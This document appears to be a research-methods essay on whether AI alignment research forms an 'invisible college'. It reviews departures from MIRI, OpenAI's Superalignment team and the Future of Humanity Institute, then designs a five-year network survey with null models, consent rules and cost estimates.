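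MIRI's retreat from research is a useful test of the claim that outsiders enter a field when a leading group withdraws. Few other organisations employed people to work on agent foundations, MIRI's theory of idealised agents. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year. The work continued on a small scale, including at Dovetail, Altair's team, but Altair had worked at MIRI himself and is hardly an outsider. Nobody appears to have checked whether people with no previous connection to the subject entered the field.

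### Where the Superalignment team went

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team aimed to build an automated researcher about as capable as a person, then use it to work out how to align much more capable systems. That December, twelve researchers published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one.

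Sutskever and Leike announced in May 2024 that they were leaving, and OpenAI dissolved their team within days. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities. Less than two weeks later he announced that he had joined Anthropic to continue the same mission, and listed weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research among his new team's topics. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June. John Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment work from Leike, left for Anthropic in August.

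Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, also moved to Anthropic, and he worked on the experiment with the findings board. Chen and colleagues cite Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement three years later, when they introduce the idea of automating alignment research. The agenda therefore moved from one company to another with at least two of the people who had worked on it.

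This fits the invisible college model reasonably well, but it also fits most of the other models. The announcement and the 2023 paper were public, so strangers could have taken up the work. If the group were a school, we would expect people to follow Leike, and some did. Anthropic shared the team's concerns and had money to hire. The agenda continued after the change of employer, which counts against the strongest version of the employer account. But Leike and his colleagues had chosen an employer that wanted the same research.

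The people who stayed would be more informative. Bowen Baker, another co-author of the 2023 paper, remained at OpenAI and later worked on monitoring models' reasoning for misbehaviour. He may have changed topic because his collaborators had left, because OpenAI preferred the new work, or because reasoning models were new and needed studying. To separate these explanations, an analyst would need to compare him with OpenAI researchers who had the same managers but few ties to the people who left.

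### How the Future of Humanity Institute wound down

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it became one of the first academic institutes to research extreme risks from AI. It closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute said that Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

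The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute and worked on one of its main agendas, had already become an independent organisation in 2021. Owain Evans, who had worked at the institute on getting AI systems to tell the truth, went on to lead Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley. After the closure, Toby Ord continued at Oxford in a different AI governance group, Anders Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and Bostrom set up the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

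The governance agenda survived because it already had its own organisation when the institute closed. The institute's broad philosophical work now depends on individuals in several places. They can still send each other drafts, but a visiting student can no longer meet them all in one building. If the evidence from German universities applies, the closure did little harm to Bostrom's or Ord's research, but more to people who would have started their careers there.

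An analyst who dated the break at the Future of Humanity Institute to April 2024 would look for effects about four years too late. People who can see a closure coming have time to find jobs and make new contacts, so the closure itself disrupts them less. Azoulay and colleagues had a similar worry that scientists who died after a long illness could have used the time for "intellectual estate planning" by choosing their successors. They could check their results against 185 sudden deaths, but the Future of Humanity Institute is a single case and allows no such comparison.

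### Too few breaks and no untouched group

Even with perfect records of who moved where, four events would provide very little evidence. The study of 112 deaths estimated an 8% loss with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2.5 percentage points. If each alignment break were as informative as one death, four of them would give a standard error about five times as large (√(112 ÷ 4) ≈ 5.3). A loss would then have to exceed about 23% before an analyst could distinguish it from chance, so a loss as large as the biologists' could have followed every one of these breaks undetected.

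There is also no suitable comparison group for the people affected. Azoulay and colleagues worried that a star's death might indirectly affect scientists in their comparison group, since co-authors of elite scientists made up 65% of the workforce they studied. They removed people who were close to one another in the network, and the results held. American medical schools had 230,000 faculty members over the period, so many people remained to compare. McAleese counted only 600 full-time technical researchers in AI safety, many of whom know someone who worked at OpenAI, took FTX money or passed through Oxford. Three of the four breaks also came within five months of each other, in a year when people founded at least 24 new safety organisations. A researcher who gained a new colleague in 2024 may have been escaping one closure, benefiting from another or joining an unrelated start-up.

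## A study that would test the model on alignment researchers

One study lasting about five years could supply much of the missing evidence. A team would ask alignment researchers about their contacts, check the answers against dated records, and follow a sample of ideas to learn how later users found them. Before collecting data, the team should publish its rules, its measures, and the results that would count against the model, so that nobody can redraw the boundary afterwards. Navaie registered a plan of this kind for the larger study of alignment papers, with at least 30 papers from four sub-areas and a second coder.

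### Three rosters

The three populations need separate rosters. For the full-time workforce, the team could list everyone who holds a job or grant for technical safety work on a chosen date, using team pages, grant announcements and corrections from employers. McAleese's 2025 estimate suggests this roster would have about 600 people, the figure used below.

The forum-linked group could include anyone who wrote at least five posts or comments on the Alignment Forum in the previous two years, plus anyone thanked in at least two alignment posts for comments on a draft. The second rule adds people who read drafts but rarely post.

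The published field is too large to survey in full. Roytburg and Miller found 4,564 people with at least two papers on safety or ethics. In a random sample of 600 from a field that size, only about 13% of the contacts people named would also be in the sample. *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) explains that such data describe each person's own contacts but can't be used to reconstruct the whole network. The team could use the sample to measure ties to outsiders and private circulation, but not to look for a core.

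People on more than one roster would answer once, and the team would analyse each roster separately. Respondents could also name people who are not on any roster. *Effects of missing data in social networks* (Kossinets, 2008) cites a study of high school romance in which more than half of the relationships were with people from outside the school. If several respondents name someone the rosters missed, the team should report a second analysis that includes that person, without changing the main one.

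### What to ask

The main question would be: "With whom did you discuss unpublished work in the past year? Name up to five people." Respondents would look through their calendars and messages, then type the names from memory.

They would still forget many people. Brewer (2000), in *Forgetting in the recall-based elicitation of personal and social networks*, reviews an experiment with 57 scientists who used an early email system. When listing the people they had recently exchanged messages with, they left out an average of 66%. Asking "anyone else?" helps only a little. In one study Brewer describes, it raised the number of names by an average of 4% in the first interview and 16% in the second.

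A list works better than memory alone, so respondents should next see the roster and tick everyone else they discussed unpublished work with. *Evaluating recognition and recall formats of social network surveys* (Sundstrom, Gambrell and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in a physics class. The 65 students who answered both surveys named 1.6 classmates on average from memory and picked 2.7 from a list. The list produced a network with 160 ties instead of 89, and its largest connected group had 111 students instead of 55. Some of this difference may come from the setting, since students used the list in class, among their classmates, and typed names from memory elsewhere.

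Respondents could also favour names near the top of a long list. Sundstrom and colleagues checked 54 surveys for a link between a student's place on the list and the number of people who picked them. They found a significant link in only six surveys, when chance alone would produce two or three. Showing half the respondents the list in reverse order would be an easy precaution.

The ticks are essential because five names can't reveal a core of 100 people. Even if the core's members named only each other, each would name just five of the other 99. Kossinets tested such limits on a large network of physics co-authors. The average number of ties stayed within 10% of its true value only if the limit was at least 1.5 times that true average, or 5.5 times if both people had to name each other. If alignment researchers have about seven contacts each, like the crystallographers Smith surveyed, the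 limit would have to be about 11 names, or 39 for mutual ties. The team can still use the five names for a narrower test, comparing the real answers with random answers under the same limit.

### Mutual pairs by chance

A mutual pair is two people who name each other, and the team can find one only if both reply. If 360 of the 600 people on the workforce roster reply, they form 360 × 359 ÷ 2 = 64,620 pairs. Someone who picks five of the other 599 people at random has a 5 in 599 chance of naming any particular person. The expected number of mutual pairs is therefore

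64,620 × (5/599)² ≈ 4.5

Multiplying the response rate by the number of names, squaring the result and halving it gives almost the same answer: (0.6 × 5)² ÷ 2 = 4.5. The size of the roster hardly affects the result. If half the people respondents named were outsiders, as with Crane's rural sociologists, the figure would fall to about 1.1.

Random naming would produce ten or more mutual pairs only about 2% of the time. A real survey would almost certainly find far more, however the field is organised, because people talk to their colleagues. Suppose the 600 people work for 50 employers with 12 staff each, and everyone names three colleagues and two outsiders. There are 3,300 pairs of colleagues, and both people reply in about 1,187 of them. If people choose among their 11 colleagues at random, the expected number of mutual pairs within the same employer is 1,187 × (3/11)² ≈ 88, about 20 times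 the total expected under random naming.

### Holding employer, city and topic fixed

The team should therefore concentrate on mutual pairs who work for different employers. Even these pairs could arise because both people work on the same topic or live in the same city. In the example, each person has 588 potential contacts at other employers. Suppose 50 of them work on the person's topic, and 20 of those 50 also live in the person's city.

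| How people choose their two outside names | Expected mutual pairs between employers |
|---|---|
| At random from all 588 | 0.7 |
| At random from the 50 on the same topic | 8.6 |
| At random from the 20 on the same topic in the same city | 21.6 |

If a survey found 22 such pairs, that would be about thirty times the first figure, but topic and city could explain all of them. Chance could also raise the 21.6 pairs expected from topic and city to about 31, so the team would need to find more than 31 to have evidence of anything else.

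Real researchers don't follow one rule, so the team needs a null model based on their actual answers. The team can sort the ties into eight kinds, depending on which of employer, city and topic the two people share. A computer then swaps names between respondents. For example, Priya and Ruth study interpretability in London, while Sam and Tomas study it in Berkeley for other employers. If Priya named Sam and Ruth named Tomas, the computer can swap the two names so that Priya names Tomas and Ruth names Sam. It makes a swap only if the number of ties of each kind stays the same and nobody names themselves or the same person twice.

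Everyone still gives and receives as many names as before. After thousands of swaps, the computer counts the pairs of people at different employers who named each other. It repeats this process to build perhaps 10,000 shuffled networks. If the real network has more such pairs than 9,900 of the shuffled ones, employer, city, topic and popularity are unlikely to explain the result.

*An optimal test for strategic interaction in social and economic network formation* (2020) sets out a similar test, which fixes the number of ties between each pair of groups. That version is too strict here, because many alignment organisations have five people or fewer. If only one tie connects two tiny organisations, the computer has nothing to swap it with. The team should also limit itself to perhaps ten broad topics. A hundred narrow ones would allow so few swaps that the shuffled networks would closely resemble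 the real one, and even a strong college could go undetected.

The null model keeps the number of ties between employers the same in every shuffled network, so the team can't use it to judge whether that number is unusually high. The team needs a comparison with another field to judge that.

A result that beats the null model also wouldn't show why people name each other. Two people at different employers might do so because they once worked together, had the same mentor or met through effective altruism. The team should repeat the shuffling while also holding fixed past employers, funders and answers to a private question about values. If the extra mutual pairs disappear when values are held fixed, that would support the epistemic community account. If they disappear when funders are held fixed, that would support the funding account.

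### Dated records and consent

Surveys measure perceived ties, and *Survey Methods for Network Data* lists the choice between these and actual exchanges as an unresolved problem. The team could collect both. Draft histories show who opened a document and when, and job histories show which researchers once worked together. Acknowledgements and forum comments can confirm some of the contacts people report. Citations show what was eventually published, as long as the team counts references to forum posts.

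A draft's history identifies its readers as well as its author, so the author's permission isn't enough to name the readers. If a reader hasn't also agreed to be named, the team should write "another reader".

Companies won't hand over confidential documents, but the team doesn't need their text. A company employee could run the team's software on internal files and export only dates, coded identities and broad topics, after a six-month delay. The company could withhold records but would have to report how many it withheld. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research that involves commercial secrets or dangerous information. The team could similarly state, for each finding, how much of the evidence outsiders can check.

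Replacing names with codes wouldn't be enough to hide people in such a small field. Anyone could identify the only interpretability researcher at a three-person non-profit in Prague. A university should therefore hold the map and publish only totals, and neither employers nor funders should see individual answers.

Some people may ask the team to delete them from the map entirely. The team should agree, although removing a person distorts the map more than a missing reply does. In Kossinets' simulations, the average number of ties stayed within 10% of the truth when up to about 30% of people failed to reply, but the limit was about 10% when the researcher left people out altogether.

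### Forty ideas

To test whether ideas spread through contacts between researchers, the team should choose 40 ideas in the first six months, before anyone knows which will matter. It could randomly draw 20 from new posts and papers and 20 from shared drafts whose authors agree to take part. The sample should include drafts because some ideas never get past that stage. A specialist would describe each idea in a few sentences so that others can recognise it later.

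Every six months, the team would look for people outside the author's organisation who had built on an idea, tested it or argued against it. It would ask each one whether they first came across the idea in conversation, a shared draft, a post or a paper. The options must also include having thought of it themselves, because otherwise the team would count every rediscovery as a transfer. Two coders who had not seen the contact map would then compare the answers with the dated records.

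The study also needs to compare each person who used the idea with someone who works on the same topic but had not used it, because people in a small field often have ties to an author whether or not they use the idea.

Forty ideas are enough to detect only large differences. If the first outside user learned of the idea through a person or a draft in 20 of 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 65%. If only 25 of the ideas ever had an outside user, the interval would be wider. Counting every later user would add less information than their number suggests, because they may have learned from one another.

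This part of the study would give defenders of alignment theory direct evidence for their case if it found that researchers had learned of ideas privately, used them successfully and still not cited them five years later. It would also test the critics' complaint about lost work by measuring how often an author abandoned an idea in a draft and a stranger later repeated it.

### A matched specialty

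The team should run the same survey in an ordinary machine-learning specialty of similar size, age and growth, with a similar share of company staff. Research on making language models cheaper to run is one candidate, since it also mixes university work with commercial secrets. The team would have to choose the specialty before seeing any data on contacts.

The same interviewers should work in both fields. *Experimenting with Networks* warns that a survey team that spends longer with people than another team may collect more names. Alignment could then look better connected only because its interviewers spent longer with each person.

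Finding a college in both fields would support Crane's model, but it would undermine the claim that alignment depends unusually heavily on informal contact.

### The seven tests

| Prediction | Measure | Data | Supports the model | Counts against it | Rival that gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core of about 100 | Size of the densest groups, compared with the null model | Ticked names | Groups of 50 to 200 that span several employers | Only small teams, or ties spread evenly | Employers and funders if groups match payrolls, otherwise an ordinary specialty |
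| Productive people link the rest | Loss of connections between teams when the analyst deletes the top 5% of authors | Ticked names and publications | Larger loss than in the null model | Teams stay as well connected | Ordinary specialty |
| Private circulation | Share of 20 recent results that people knew before release | Survey and draft dates | Core members knew most of them, others few | Most people learned at release | Ordinary specialty |
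| Staged growth | Newcomers, contacts per person and dates of influential ideas | Yearly rosters, repeated surveys and citations | Contact is densest during fast growth, and early ideas matter most | Steady recruitment and equally important new ideas throughout | Employers and funders if newcomers follow grants |
| Ties to outsiders | Share of the five names from other fields | Surveys in both specialties | Within 10 percentage points of the matched specialty, or higher | More than 10 points lower | School |
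| Later citations | Citations between people who shared drafts, compared with similar pairs who did not | Draft histories, papers and posts | More citations within five years | No difference after five years | Ordinary specialty |
| Damage from losses | Outside ties and speed of picking up ideas after a contact leaves | Repeated surveys, job moves and the 40 ideas | Clear decline compared with similar people | No decline | Ordinary specialty, or funders if only people who lost money decline |

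The first survey would test the predictions about the core, the productive people, private circulation and outside ties. The other predictions need repeated surveys, perhaps in the first, third and fifth years. Five years would cover only part of a growth curve, so the test of staged growth would still be the weakest.

The test of losses would have more cases than the four sudden breaks described earlier. If 10% of the people on the workforce roster left the field each year, about 245 of the original 600 would be gone after five years. At the same rate, only about 12 of the 30 best-connected people would leave. The team could therefore estimate the effect of losing an ordinary contact reasonably well, but would learn much less about the effect of losing a broker.

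### Missing replies and company secrecy

A response rate of 60% is a little too low. Kossinets found that 70% was about the minimum for a good estimate of the average number of ties, which would mean 420 replies. With 360 replies, neither person replies in about 16% of pairs, compared with 9% at 420. Kossinets's simulations removed people at random, and real gaps are likely to be worse. Smith, Moody and Morgan (2017), in *Network sampling coverage II*, found that the bias grows when central people are missing. In alignment, the busiest and best-connected people may well be the least likely to reply.

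The team should keep non-respondents on the map and use the answers in which others named them. *Network sampling coverage III* (Smith, Morgan and Moody, 2022) found that dropping non-respondents was almost always the worst option. *Missing Network Data*, an online tutorial, has an example based on friendships among 72 women in a sorority, with the answers of 14 removed. The true value of one measure of closeness was 0.15. Dropping the 14 women gave 0.11, and assuming that they returned every friendship others reported gave 0.16. Assuming that they returned none gave 0.09, which was worse than dropping them.

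The assumption that worked best there would ruin the test of mutual pairs by creating the pairs the team wants to count, so that test should use only pairs in which both people replied. Filled-in ties are safer for measuring how far news could travel, provided that the team reports results with and without them.

A company's refusal would be harder to correct for. If an employer with 100 of the 600 people told its staff not to answer, the map would lose every tie among them and every mutual pair that included one of them. A college centred on that company could look like a few scattered outsiders. The team should decide in advance not to report that a core is absent if fewer than half the staff of any large employer reply. It could still publish the other responses as a study of researchers outside that company.

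### Cost

The main expense would be staff. Three people for two years and one person for the next three comes to nine person-years, or $1.35 million at $150,000 a year. Paying survey respondents $100 per round for three rounds would add $300,000, if each round has 1,000 respondents across all the rosters and the comparison specialty. The total of $1.65 million, before legal fees, is less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving has given to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024.

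Respondents would also spend about half an hour each per round, or 1,500 hours in all. A single round on the workforce roster would take only 180 hours and cost less than $200,000, with one researcher working for a year. It could show whether enough people reply, and whether the large companies let them, before anyone pays for the other four years.
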